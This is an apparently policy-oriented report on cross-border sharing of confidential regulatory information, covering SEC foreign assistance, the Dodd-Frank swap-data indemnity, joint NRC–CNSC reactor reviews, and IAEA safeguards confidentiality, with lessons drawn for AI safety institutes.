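Section 24(d) lets the SEC refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for records it received from foreign regulators, on much the same conditions and with the same exceptions as the bank supervisors' statute. The Malaysian regulator, for instance, would have to state in good faith that publication would break Malaysian law. Since 2010 the SEC has kept its legal privileges when it shares privileged material with a foreign securities authority.

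Section 24 covers files that the SEC already has. In a 1988 speech, an SEC commissioner announced that Congress had just given the agency power to gather new evidence for foreign regulators. Under the provision, as reproduced by FindLaw, the foreign regulator must state that it is investigating a possible breach of its securities laws. In deciding whether to help, the SEC considers whether the other regulator would do the same in return and whether helping would harm the American public interest, according to its *International Enforcement Assistance*.

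### The indemnity that nobody signed

A *swap* is a contract in which two parties agree to exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a system for reporting swaps to central databases called *swap data repositories*. In Treasury & Risk's *SEC Wants Change in Dodd-Frank* (2012), the size of the global market is given as $708 trillion. (Such totals count the sums on which the payments are based, which are far larger than the payments.)

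Foreign regulators needed this data too. A German supervisor, for example, might want to know how much a German bank had at stake in swaps with American firms. Dodd-Frank let a repository share the data with such a supervisor only if the supervisor agreed in writing to keep it confidential. The supervisor also had to indemnify the repository and its American regulator for "any expenses arising from litigation relating to the information provided".

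The indemnity was meant to protect confidentiality, according to FIA (2016), a derivatives trade association. It seems fair that an agency that leaks a bank's positions should pay for the lawsuit, but the wording did not limit the indemnity to leaks or other wrongdoing by the supervisor. If a bank sued the repository simply for sharing its data, the supervisor might have had to pay the repository's legal bill.

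The House Committee on Financial Services' *Swap Data Repository and Clearinghouse Indemnification Correction Act of 2012* (2012) reports testimony by Ethiopis Tafara, the SEC's head of international affairs, that American agencies and most foreign ones lacked the legal authority to sign such a promise. The European securities regulator also objected that indemnities undermined the trust regulators relied on when exchanging information.

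Foreign regulators considered imposing the same condition on American requests, which would have cut the SEC off from data held abroad. The committee also warned that these regulators might build their own repositories, which would have left several incomplete databases instead of the overall view of the market that the reporting system was supposed to provide.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, tried to narrow the problem without Congress, as its *Amendments to the Swap Data Access Provisions of Part 49* (2018) describes. In 2011 it exempted foreign authorities that also supervised the repository. European regulators doubted that this would work, according to *CFTC repository rule won't save regulators from data leak bills*. In 2012 the CFTC clarified that a foreign authority could skip both conditions if its own country had registered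 or recognised the repository and the data had been reported under that country's rules. That helped the German supervisor with data collected under its own rules, but not with swaps reported only under American rules.

A repeal bill cleared the House committee in March 2012 but did not become law. The House debated another in July 2015, when a supporter called it "a targeted correction", according to the Congressional Record (2015). Congress then put the repeal into a transportation bill, which President Obama signed on 4 December 2015. The repeal kept the written promise of confidentiality. The CFTC did not remove the indemnity from its own rules until 2018, when it noted that no authority, American or foreign, had ever signed one of the agreements. The indemnity was probably not the only reason none had signed, since the CFTC's 2011 rules had not named any particular foreign regulator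 as eligible.

Dodd-Frank directed repositories to share data, but the indemnity worked much like a ban for any authority that could not sign it and had no exemption. The drafters could have found the problem by asking the SEC whether it could sign the same promise. The indemnity also added little secrecy beyond the confidentiality agreement, because paying a legal bill does not make leaked data secret again. Drug companies can accept a similar risk when they sign the FDA's hold-harmless clause, but a company can usually decide for itself what liabilities to take on, while a public agency often needs its legislature's permission.

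### Requests and routine exchange

The IOSCO memoranda work best when a regulator already suspects wrongdoing. Each request must describe an investigation or similar matter and the laws that someone may have broken. Reviewers who discuss a new cancer drug every month would struggle to make such a request, because nobody has done anything wrong and they may not yet know which document they need.

Signatories are supposed to send each other useful information without waiting for a request, but this too is meant to help enforce securities laws. Regulators in the Asia-Pacific region use a separate text for routine supervision, the *Supervisory MMoU* (2023), in which they note that the IOSCO memoranda primarily cover enforcement. In a 2025 review of crypto-asset regulation, IOSCO found that regulators made relatively limited use of existing channels for sharing information across borders and recommended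 better ways to cooperate beyond enforcement.

A common memorandum would save the AI institutes' network some negotiation, since its ten founding members could otherwise need 45 separate agreements, one for each pair. The institutes could borrow IOSCO's limits on use, its duty to warn of court demands and its ban on using information for competitive advantage, which would matter if a government also backed a domestic AI company. The two lists of signatories would suit a network in which some institutes have more legal powers than others. But institutes that can't compel a developer to produce evidence couldn't offer the help that makes the IOSCO memorandum valuable. An institute that had promised a developer secrecy also couldn't truthfully state that nothing prevented it from sharing. The memorandum would therefore have to cover routine exchange, and it would work mainly for test reports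 and transcripts that developers had already agreed to share with the whole network. The institutes should also leave out any indemnity unless each has checked that it could sign one.

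## Nuclear safety regulators and reactor vendors' data

Securities regulators mostly help each other after someone may have broken the law, but nuclear regulators often cooperate before a reactor is built, because the company that designed it has asked them to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) have jointly reviewed parts of new reactor designs since 2019, and Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) joined them in 2024. The company usually gives its confidential documents to each regulator itself, so they need a statutory gateway less than the FDA or the Federal Reserve does.

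### How a vendor keeps its data secret

A reactor *vendor* designs and sells reactors. Before anyone applies to build one, the vendor may send the NRC a *white paper* that outlines an idea, and ask for comments. It may also seek approval for one part of the design or one method of analysis by sending a *topical report* that describes it in detail.

The NRC normally publishes its final licensing records, including letters to and from applicants. Section 2.390 of title 10, in the eCFR's *Public inspections, exemptions, requests for withholding*, puts the work of preventing this on the vendor. When it submits a document, it has to:

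1. mark every page that contains secrets, and give the reason for secrecy next to each one;
2. enclose an affidavit that identifies the secret passages and the specific harm that publishing them would do.

The NRC may publish an unmarked document and has no duty to check it for secrets first. A senior manager must sign the affidavit a company uses to request confidentiality. The affidavit must come from the owner of the information, even if another company submits the document, which avoids the FDA's difficulty with suppliers' secrets.

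The NRC then decides whether the information is really confidential, considering for example whether the owner has kept it secret and whether it is already in public sources. If it is confidential, the NRC weighs the vendor's competitive position against the public's right "to be fully apprised" of the reasons for a licensing decision. The rule therefore allows the NRC to publish even a genuine trade secret, which the FDA could not do. If the NRC decides against the vendor, it gives the vendor its reasons and a publication date but doesn't return the document. In other circumstances a vendor can withdraw a document, unless the NRC has already based an official decision on it or somebody has requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

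In *Affidavit AW-23-060*, Schoedel, Westinghouse's licensing manager for its eVinci reactor, asked the NRC to withhold the secret portions of one report, and the company supplied a public version of the rest. Schoedel (2025) claimed in a July affidavit that another submission was secret throughout, so a redacted copy "would be of no value to the public".

Section 2.390 also treats a submission as permission for the NRC to make and distribute the copies it needs for its official work. A lawyer might argue that this covers a copy for a foreign regulator reviewing the same design. The question has largely not arisen in the joint reviews, because the vendor gives its data to both regulators.

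### Layers of memoranda

Each pair of the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators (the NRC, CNSC and ONR) has a general memorandum of understanding on nuclear safety. The NRC and CNSC signed their current one in March 2023, and each signed one with the ONR in October 2020. More specific memoranda on new types of reactor are based on these. The NRC and CNSC agreed the first in August 2019. On 12 March 2024, all three regulators replaced it and a similar CNSC–ONR memorandum with the *Memorandum of Cooperation on Advanced Reactor and Small Modular Reactor Technologies*.

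The 2024 memorandum contains no secrecy rules of its own. Information is "expected to continue to be protected" under the general memoranda, even after the cooperation ends. The drug regulators' Pediatric Cluster works the same way. The 2024 memorandum "does not constitute a legally binding agreement", and a regulator can leave on 30 days' notice. The 2019 version, which the CNSC has published, set the notice period at 180 days.

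Neither memorandum mentions the vendor's consent, but the CNSC and NRC addressed it in their *Terms of reference for the Memorandum of Cooperation*, which they approved in January 2020 for the earlier memorandum. Unlike bank supervisors, the two regulators undertook to "abide by any agreements with reactor design developers" about sharing the developers' information. They also planned to communicate through a password-protected platform and to consult each other on what they told third parties.

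The vendor also decides whether to propose a joint review, according to the NRC's *FAQs* on the 2024 memorandum. It has to submit a work plan that all the participating regulators accept, and the plan must explain how the vendor is sharing its design with them. A vendor can exclude a regulator by not naming it in the proposal.

The NRC prefers to work with a small group of regulators with similar experience. To take part fully, a newcomer needs suitable information-sharing agreements, enough staff, and an application for the same design at a similar stage. The NRC encourages other countries to adopt the decisions of a regulator they trust and do some checks of their own. Poland, which has never had a nuclear power plant, takes part as an observer, as Wald (2025) reports in *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*.

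### One containment design, two regulators

GE Hitachi's BWRX-300 is a boiling-water reactor of about 300 megawatts, less than a third the size of many existing ones. The vendor had a customer in Canada, Ontario Power Generation (OPG), and another in the United States, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), so it asked the two countries' regulators to cooperate. Under the CNSC and NRC's *Charter* (2022), the three companies suggest topics for joint review and the regulators write a work plan for each. The charter's ultimate goal is for the regulators to review safety jointly or accept each other's technical conclusions.

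One topic was the containment, the shell meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. GE Hitachi wanted to build it, and the building around it, from modules with concrete between two steel plates. No design code in either country covered this method, so it was a good topic for a joint review because both regulators had to answer the same new engineering question.

GE Hitachi submitted a white paper in October 2022. In their work plan, *CNSC/NRC Cooperation in Pre-application Review Activities*, the CNSC and NRC expected the company to give them both the same information at about the same time. The company therefore consented to this sharing by delivering the documents.

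In April 2023 staff from the NRC and CNSC went to Purdue University, at GE Hitachi's invitation, to watch one of 15 tests on scale models. The regulators' *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel and Reactor Building* (2025) describes the test. Engineers applied a steady force to a one-third-scale joint between a wall and its foundation, to imitate the pressure of the surrounding earth. They then pushed the wall back and forth with increasing force, as an earthquake would. They stopped at three times the displacement at which the steel had begun to yield, and the joint was still intact.

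GE Hitachi submitted the full topical report the next month. The regulators questioned the company in a joint audit, then followed up separately. The NRC sent formal requests for more information to GE Hitachi, while the CNSC sent comments to OPG, which had included the report in its Canadian licence application. GE Hitachi revised the report twice during the reviews. The NRC issued its safety evaluation in August 2024. The CNSC licensed OPG to build the reactor in spring 2025 (March according to the joint report, April according to the NRC's website).

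The two staffs published their joint conclusion in December 2025. They found that the method was an acceptable way to meet both countries' requirements, but they wanted more detail on matters such as corrosion, inspection and the connections between modules. The CNSC also needed to see that the design allowed for ageing, as Canadian rules require. The joint report binds neither regulator. It came out 16 months after the NRC's evaluation and at least eight months after the Canadian licence, so it can't have informed either decision, although the joint audit could have.

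Information did not always arrive promptly, even with a cooperative vendor. When the joint report was written, the CNSC had received results only from the first round of testing. It declined to comment on the later rounds, which covered the type of module that the BWRX-300 will actually use.

The regulators had to pay more attention to the vendor's consent when only one of them was receiving documents. The CNSC wanted to use the NRC's earlier reviews of the BWRX-300's fuel, which existing reactors use. OPG was sending fuel documents to the CNSC for its licence, but the NRC had no matching application. The fuel work plan, also titled *CNSC/NRC Cooperation in Pre-application Review Activities*, therefore specified that GE Hitachi and OPG would "need to agree to share key information" with the other regulator. The NRC could share its own expertise more freely. According to Wald, it trained Canadian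 staff on boiling-water reactors and gave them the computer codes it uses to analyse the fuel.

NRC officials do not expect the two countries to move from joint reviews to joint licences. One of them, Jeremy Bowen, told Wald that national sovereignty and different regulatory structures prevent it.

### Westinghouse's eVinci

Westinghouse wants to load the fuel into its small eVinci reactor at an American factory and ship the reactor to its customers, some of them in Canada. Regulators in both countries are used to reactors that receive their fuel on site. Westinghouse (2023) announced that it would submit reports on eVinci to the NRC and the CNSC for joint review. It submitted the report on the factory in April 2024.

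In the public version, *Factory Manufacturing and Assembly of the eVinci Microreactor* (2024), Westinghouse blanked out secrets, including the list of factory buildings and parts of its questions to the regulators. Some questions were for only one regulator. For instance, Westinghouse asked the CNSC how it would oversee work at a factory in the United States. The company also raised an American rule that lets a finished reactor leave the factory only for a site that already has the right permit or licence.

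That June, Westinghouse presented confidential slides to the two regulators at a two-day meeting. It sent the slides to the NRC afterwards, according to its *Transmittal of Presentation from CNSC/NRC Technical Exchange on June 19-20, 2024* (2024). The regulators issued their joint report on the factory plans in December 2025, according to the NRC's *Collaborative Projects* page. That was 20 months after Westinghouse had asked, a long time for a company still deciding how to apply for its licences.

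### Has cooperation saved time?

Neither regulator appears to have published figures for the time or work saved by collaborating. A CNSC spokesperson told Wald that collaboration on the BWRX-300 had been "particularly successful in adding efficiency and rigor", and the NRC has pointed to the eight joint reports that the two had issued by 2024. Those reports show that the staffs can work together, but not that working together was faster. In the work plans for the containment and the fuel, the regulators promised only that sharing experience would not affect their licensing schedules. They could test whether collaboration saves work by comparing the hours their reviewers spend on a joint topic with the hours they spend on a similar topic that each regulator reviews alone.

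The cooperation has at least continued despite political strain. In March 2025 Wald described how a trade war had strengthened calls in Canada for a Canadian reactor instead of an American one. In May President Trump ordered an overhaul of the NRC in Executive Order 14300. The NRC and the CNSC still issued the two joint reports that December. They published another in April 2026, comparing their examinations for reactor operators as a step towards a possible common exam. In May 2026 the NRC listed three BWRX-300 topics under joint review, including the reactor's control systems. It was also reviewing TVA's application to build a BWRX-300 in Tennessee and exchanging information with ONR about a reactor from another vendor, Holtec.

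### When the vendor's consent is not enough

A vendor can waive commercial secrecy, but it can't waive export controls, which governments impose to stop other countries or terrorists from misusing nuclear technology. The CNSC and NRC list "proprietary" and "export-controlled" information separately in their terms of reference, though a single document can be both.

If GE Hitachi agreed to let the CNSC send a confidential fuel report to Poland's regulator, the company would have no grounds to object to the loss of a trade secret, but sending any controlled American technology in the report might still require the US government's permission. The CNSC's memorandum with Poland excludes reactor design information that "cannot be shared owing to the application of law", even if the vendor consents. The NRC's publication rule also protects reports on how a plant guards its nuclear material, which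 would probably be more useful to a thief than to a competitor.

### The three requests

Reactor reviews resemble the work of AI institutes in several ways. The product is not yet in use, only a few authorities have the expertise to assess it, and each reaches its own conclusions. Talks before a licence application are also voluntary, like most AI testing.

To meet the first request, institutes A and B could write a joint test report, with a public version, and still draw separate conclusions. The developer could meet much of the second request by sending its technical documents to both institutes, so that A would not have to pass them on. A would still need its own authority to share the transcripts. If the transcripts showed how to make a weapon, security law might forbid A to send them abroad even with the developer's consent.

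The visit to Purdue suggests a partial answer to the third request. A developer could invite staff from both institutes to watch the same test of its model. But B wants to put its own questions to the model, and the regulators at Purdue only watched a test that other people were running.

Letting the company propose the topics for joint review is also riskier with AI than with nuclear reactors. GE Hitachi could suggest the containment, but regulators would still examine the rest of its reactor, because its customers can't build without a licence in each country. An AI developer could suggest only the tests it expected its model to pass, and the institutes usually couldn't insist on the others.

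## IAEA safeguards: confidentiality by treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, inspects nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts their uranium or plutonium to weapons, work it calls *safeguards*. The joint reviews of the BWRX-300, by contrast, aimed to prevent accidents. Under safeguards, a state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and inspectors compare the declaration with the plants' records and their own measurements. Joining the IAEA does not by itself oblige a state to accept inspections (Rockwood 2013, *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards*). The state has to consent, usually by signing a safeguards agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

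In the earlier cases, one national authority gave a company's secrets to another. Under IAEA safeguards, a state reports to an international body, which does not pass the information to other regulators. If inspectors learn how a Japanese company makes its fuel, Brazil's nuclear regulator can't get those details from the IAEA. Brazil mostly gets the IAEA's conclusion about whether Japan's nuclear material is where it should be.

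### The clauses

The IAEA's founding Statute forbids the Director General and staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. Iran quoted this clause and most of the other relevant ones in a complaint that the IAEA published as *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

Safeguards agreements follow two main models, both reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The older, INFCIRC/66, dates from the 1960s and covers particular materials and plants. The IAEA has agreements of this limited kind with Israel, India and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. The newer, INFCIRC/153 of 1972, is for NPT members and covers all their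 peaceful nuclear material.

Under both models, the IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". It may not give what it learns to any state, organisation or person, except staff who need it and its Board of Governors, which represents 35 countries. Even then, it may share specific information only as far as its job requires.

The two models differ on publication. Under INFCIRC/66, the Board can decide on its own to publish a summarised list of the items under safeguards. Under INFCIRC/153, it can publish summarised information on nuclear material only if the states directly concerned agree. States that opened all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspection therefore got more control over what the Board publishes.

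Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site and access to some research that involves no nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. Because wider access puts more secrets at risk, the Protocol adds protections. Article 7 lets a state request *managed access*, which allows inspectors to make the necessary checks without seeing unrelated secrets. Article 15 requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" against disclosure, with rules on handling information, conditions of employment for staff, and procedures for alleged breaches.

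The Board endorsed this regime in March 1997 and later adopted a supplement to it. According to Iran, the committee drafting the Protocol assumed that the Board would adopt the regime before the Protocol or at the same time. This assumption was sensible, because a government deciding whether to open more buildings to inspectors would want to know how the IAEA would protect what they saw there.

### How the IAEA limits what people know

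The simplest way to protect confidential information is to collect less of it. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA may require only the minimum information it needs. The NPT allows some military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine propulsion, and a state may take material out of safeguards for such a use without giving the IAEA classified knowledge of the activity.

IAEA staff may see safeguards information only if their duties require it. Their duty of secrecy continues after they leave, and they may not use what they learned for private advantage. Departing employees must confirm that they are not taking confidential safeguards documents with them, according to Iran's letter. A state may ask the IAEA to classify a document as confidential, and the IAEA can't declassify it without that state's consent.

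The IAEA's Board receives more information than the public does. In *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), the agency's staff asked the Board to release only the main statement, the background to it and a summary, but the report itself is available on a private blog.

A state can ask the IAEA to examine its most sensitive plant designs on the state's premises. The state doesn't have to send a copy to Vienna, as long as inspectors can readily come back and look again.

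An American company can use this protection through the NRC, which normally forwards the company's safeguards information to the IAEA. The procedure is in section 75.13 of title 10 of the federal regulations, which the NRC publishes as *Communication of information to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)*:

1. When the company submits the information, it identifies the sensitive parts and gives full reasons for not sending them to the IAEA. It must customarily hold them in confidence.
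2. The NRC weighs the company's concerns, including its competitive position, against the US promise to cooperate with the IAEA. It also considers the IAEA's own duty to protect secrets.
3. If the NRC agrees, it chooses a place where the IAEA can readily examine the information, and tells the company.

The company has to cite section 75.13 specifically. A request to keep the same document from the public under section 2.390, the procedure reactor vendors use, does not count. The NRC could therefore still send the IAEA a document that the company has marked as secret on every page.

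Normally the IAEA can still read the document. The NRC may also bar inspectors from examining certain information at all, but only where the safeguards agreements allow it. A separate US statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, bars inspections under the Additional Protocol from covering pricing, sales, personnel, patent and research data unless the Protocol requires access.

### One managed-access inspection

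Suppose a company has a declared fuel plant and, on the same site, a workshop where it is developing a new machine for pressing uranium into pellets. The IAEA wants to check that nobody is secretly enriching uranium in the workshop. The company doesn't want outsiders to study its press. An inspection might go like this:

1. The government asks for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information. It could also ask in order to meet safety or security requirements, or to keep inspectors from learning something that would help others build weapons.
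2. The company covers the press, turns off the computer screens and puts away the drawings.
3. The inspectors walk through the building looking for enrichment equipment. They check that the object under the cover could not be a set of centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.
4. They wipe dust from the surfaces and send it to a laboratory. If someone has enriched uranium there, particles may remain even after the equipment has gone.

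Under Article 7, these arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The company can hide how its press works as long as inspectors can still confirm that the machine is a press. If the cover were large enough to conceal centrifuges and the dust samples were inconclusive, the company would have to reveal more or find another way to show that there were no centrifuges.

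A European treaty on conventional weapons contains a more precise example. Under its *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection*, if a host claims that an armoured vehicle only looks like a troop carrier, inspectors can have its doors or hatches opened and look in from outside to confirm that it couldn't carry an infantry squad. The host may keep sensitive equipment inside covered.

Covers are less useful when the object inspectors must identify is secret, such as a nuclear warhead. The UK government (2010) described an exercise in which Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played an inspector from a country without them. The British team visited a mock-up facility in December 2008 to learn its layout and procedures, and returned for a monitoring visit in June 2009. The two countries also worked on an *information barrier*, a device that measures radiation from a hidden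 object but shows inspectors only whether the result matches what the host declared. Both sides have to trust the device, since it could reveal the host's secret or the host could rig it to mislead the inspectors. UKNI (2012), the two countries' joint initiative, described the work as a process of building trust.

### Iran's complaints

Iran has complained for about two decades that the IAEA fails to protect its information. In 2005 it objected that Western media were getting confidential reports before the Board met. It also asked the IAEA to consider the risk of armed attacks on Iranian nuclear sites.

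In the 2021 letter, Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that these reports were too detailed and that too many people could read them. He said that more than 1,000 people, including some who no longer worked at their countries' missions, had access to GovAtom, the website the IAEA uses to distribute the reports. He wanted the IAEA to give the reports only to Board members, not to every member state. He also accused former IAEA officials of breaking their duty of secrecy.

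The complaint about detail has some support in the legal texts. As Iran describes it, a technical supplement to its safeguards agreement lets the IAEA publish a list of facilities and the amounts of nuclear material in *effective kilograms*, which for enriched uranium means the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The reports gave amounts in grams and described how facilities were built and run. But the public would learn very little from effective kilograms. Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to an IAEA figure reported by Sentinel Colorado. If all of it were at 60%, it would come to about 159 effective kilograms, the same as nearly four tonnes at 20%, which is much further from weapons grade.

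Iran also argued that the IAEA could not publish the reports without its consent, and INFCIRC/153 seems to support that. Yet the IAEA's September 2025 report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), is on the agency's website, although its cover is marked "For official use only". The IAEA could reply that the Statute provides for reporting a state's violations to all its members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. That would justify telling other governments, but not necessarily the public.

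Confidential IAEA reports do reach the press. On 13 November 2026 the IAEA circulated one on Iran, and Reuters and the Associated Press had both seen it that day, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Iranian news site Tabnak also published what it called the exclusive text, in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). None of this establishes that IAEA staff leaked the report, because many governments had copies.

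The more serious allegation is that the IAEA gives Iran's secrets to Israel. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, Iranian media published documents that they said showed coordination between Israel and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General. Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) reported that they included a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016, when Grossi was Argentina's ambassador and not yet head of the IAEA. Ynet's *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* reported that Iranian sources also claimed somebody had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel.

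Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) reported that the documents didn't appear to contain concrete evidence, and The Jerusalem Post wrote that some were already public. Both papers are Israeli and so not neutral on this subject, but a request for a meeting is weak evidence that anyone handed over inspection data.

After the attack, Iran accused the IAEA of disclosing information that helped Israel choose its targets. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) treated this as unproven. Israeli planners plausibly read the IAEA's reports, since journalists had been reading them for years. That would be a reason to put less in the reports, but would not mean that inspectors were spying.

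The IAEA made its own accusation in June 2025, when Grossi cited "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential IAEA documents some years earlier, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*. If he was right, the IAEA had failed to protect its files from a state it was inspecting, which should worry other states too. But the claim comes from the IAEA, which is a party to the dispute.

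The argument continued in March 2026, when Grossi said publicly that a new Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan was underground and that inspectors had not visited it. Iran's mission in Vienna warned that unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information could break the IAEA's obligations, according to Iran International's *Iran mission to Vienna rebukes IAEA chief over nuclear disclosure remarks*. In November the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused Grossi of relaying information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). The IAEA stated in its report that month that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location, so it could not have disclosed that detail.

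Iran also wrote to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A confidentiality clause cannot stop another government from offering IAEA employees money, so the IAEA also has to limit what any one employee can see.

### What a state can do after a leak

A state that believes the IAEA has leaked its secrets can demand consultations or ask the Board to consider the matter. Under INFCIRC/153, it can also take most disputes to arbitration. To win, it would have to show that the leak came from the IAEA and not from a government that had received the same information. Winning would not make the information secret again. A lawsuit in a national court would be harder, because the agreements also give the IAEA and its staff legal immunities. Gharibabadi promised legal action over a leaked report, apparently in late 2020, according to Asharq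 Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

In the 2021 letter, he asked the IAEA to consider creating a Confidentiality Commission to settle such disputes and recommend improvements. He noted that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already had a similar arrangement. A commission could investigate without waiting for a state to start arbitration, but it would have little power over a government that gave a report to a journalist.

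A state can also object to particular inspectors, and the IAEA must then propose others. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board.

A state can't lawfully stop cooperating with the IAEA over a leak, because its safeguards obligations continue. The FDA, whose sharing is voluntary, could respond to a leak by no longer sending information to the EMA. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. By Tabnak's account, Grossi replied that a state could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. He has since offered to consider Iran's legitimate safety and security concerns and urged it to take gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return. As of November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into the bombed sites. Its main stated reason is the threat of further attacks, so better confidentiality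 alone would probably not bring them back.

### Could a treaty body answer the three requests?

Suppose an international body modelled on the IAEA tested unreleased models, and institute B sent it the three requests. The body could answer the first request only partly, by giving B a conclusion, such as whether the model had passed an agreed test, but not the full test report. B's government might receive more detail if it sat on the body's board. The IAEA's reports reach the press quickly, so the body should leave out of its board reports anything that would be dangerous if made public.

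The second request would mostly fail, because a body with the IAEA's rules could not pass transcripts or technical documents to B. The body's own inspectors could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices, as IAEA inspectors do with reactor designs.

The IAEA's methods could help most with access to the unreleased model, though again the body's inspectors would get the access instead of B's staff. The developer could let them test the model without revealing its training methods. The treaty would need to depart from INFCIRC/66, which forbids inspectors to operate a plant or tell its staff to carry out a particular operation. Inspectors can count uranium under that rule, but to test an AI model they must give it tasks and see what it does.

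## Memorandum, statute or treaty: what each can bind

The IAEA's secrecy rules are set out in binding agreements, while the FDA and the EMA rely on letters that neither could enforce in court. Memoranda, statutes and treaties bind different people, so a treaty can leave out people whom only a statute or a letter covers. A treaty is therefore not always safer, despite its greater legal force.

"Memorandum" here means any written arrangement between authorities, including a confidentiality commitment, that creates no legal duty. A statute is a law passed by one country's legislature, and regulations made under it are also law within the limits it sets. A treaty is any agreement that binds its parties under international law, whether or not the US Senate voted on it.

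| | Memorandum | Statute | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody in law, though the signatories expect each other to follow it | Officials, companies and courts in the country that passed it | The states and international organisations that are parties |
| What legal bar it can lift | None by itself, but it can meet a condition in a statute | That country's own bans on disclosure | A domestic ban, but only where domestic law gives the treaty that effect |
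| Who can change it | The authorities that signed it; one can usually leave alone at short notice | The legislature | The parties together; one can leave alone if the treaty allows it |
| What follows a breach | The other side may stop sharing | Prosecution, dismissal or a lawsuit, depending on the statute | Claims between the parties, such as consultations, suspension or arbitration |

### Why one is rarely enough

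A memorandum can't authorise what a statute forbids. The FDA has only the powers that Congress gives it, so its letters to the EMA from 2003 onwards left the ban on sharing trade secrets in place. Its 1993 rule on commercial information had legal force because the FDA made it under powers from Congress, whereas a letter to a foreign agency is not law. Likewise, if a statute forbids an AI institute to show a developer's documents to outsiders, a memorandum with another institute won't change that.

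A statute can't bind the foreign recipient. Congress can decide what the FDA may send and punish an employee who sends too much, but it can't order a court in Luxembourg to keep a file confidential. It can only set conditions for sharing, as in section 708(c), which bars the FDA from sharing a trade secret until the foreign government has promised in writing to protect it. This gives the foreign government a reason to promise, but the Dodd-Frank indemnity showed that authorities may refuse to sign if the condition is too demanding.

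A treaty binds the recipient's state, but someone who wants a document will sue an agency in a national court, and a prosecutor normally needs a crime defined in national law. Some courts, including American ones, apply certain treaties directly, so a treaty can occasionally have the same effect as a statute. But a general promise of confidentiality is a weak basis for protecting companies' secrets, because it doesn't create an offence or specify which requests a records officer should refuse.

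Because of these limits, working regimes combine legal bases, but not every regime needs all three. Bank supervisors rely mostly on statutes and memoranda. A treaty becomes useful when governments want a duty to share, or a right to inspect, that doesn't depend on the goodwill of whoever runs the agency.

### The agreement on drug factory inspections

The United States and the European Community signed an agreement in 1998 to accept each other's checks on products ranging from telephones to pleasure boats. One annex covered inspections of medicine factories.

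Article 17 of the *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* forbids either side to disclose to the public any trade secrets exchanged under the agreement. It doesn't authorise the FDA to share trade secrets in the first place, and section 301(j) still prohibited the agency from doing so. The article also requires each side to keep information confidential only "to the extent required under its laws", so the protection depends a good deal on domestic law.

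The two sides replaced the annex in 2017 with the text in *Decision No 1/2017* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). The new Article 10 requires an authority to send a requested inspection report within 30 days if the factory's products are already on sale. Article 16 requires the parties to set up "appropriate arrangements" for exchanging such documents. The annex doesn't specify whether a report must include trade secrets. Without another legal basis for sharing them, the FDA could probably have met its duty only by sending a redacted copy.

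Section 708(c) permits the FDA to share trade secrets if the recipient agrees in writing to keep them secret. The FDA accepted the commitment of August 2017 as meeting that condition, even though its signatories disclaim any legal obligation. The commitment has legal effect only through the statute. If the EMA withdrew its promise, the FDA would presumably lose its authority to send the EMA trade secrets.

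The whole process took about twenty years:

- **November 1997:** Congress gave the FDA 180 days to publish a plan for mutual recognition of manufacturing inspections, according to a note in the U.S. Code.
- **1998:** The two sides signed the agreement. It was "not yet implemented" for medicines in March 2017, according to the European Medicines Agency's *European and US regulators agree on mutual recognition of inspections*.
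- **July 2012:** Congress passed section 708(c). In the same law it enacted the U.S. Code's *Recognition of foreign government inspections* (2012), which lets the FDA make arrangements to recognise foreign inspections.
- **May 2014:** The FDA and the EMA began to evaluate each other's inspection systems. FDA staff watched British and Norwegian auditors examine Sweden's inspectorate, then observed 13 more audits, according to RAPS (2017).
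- **June 2016:** An FDA official, Dara Corrigan, explained that the agency had received unredacted reports from the EMA for years but that its policy prevented it from sharing trade secrets in its own, as NovaMedica (2016) reported.
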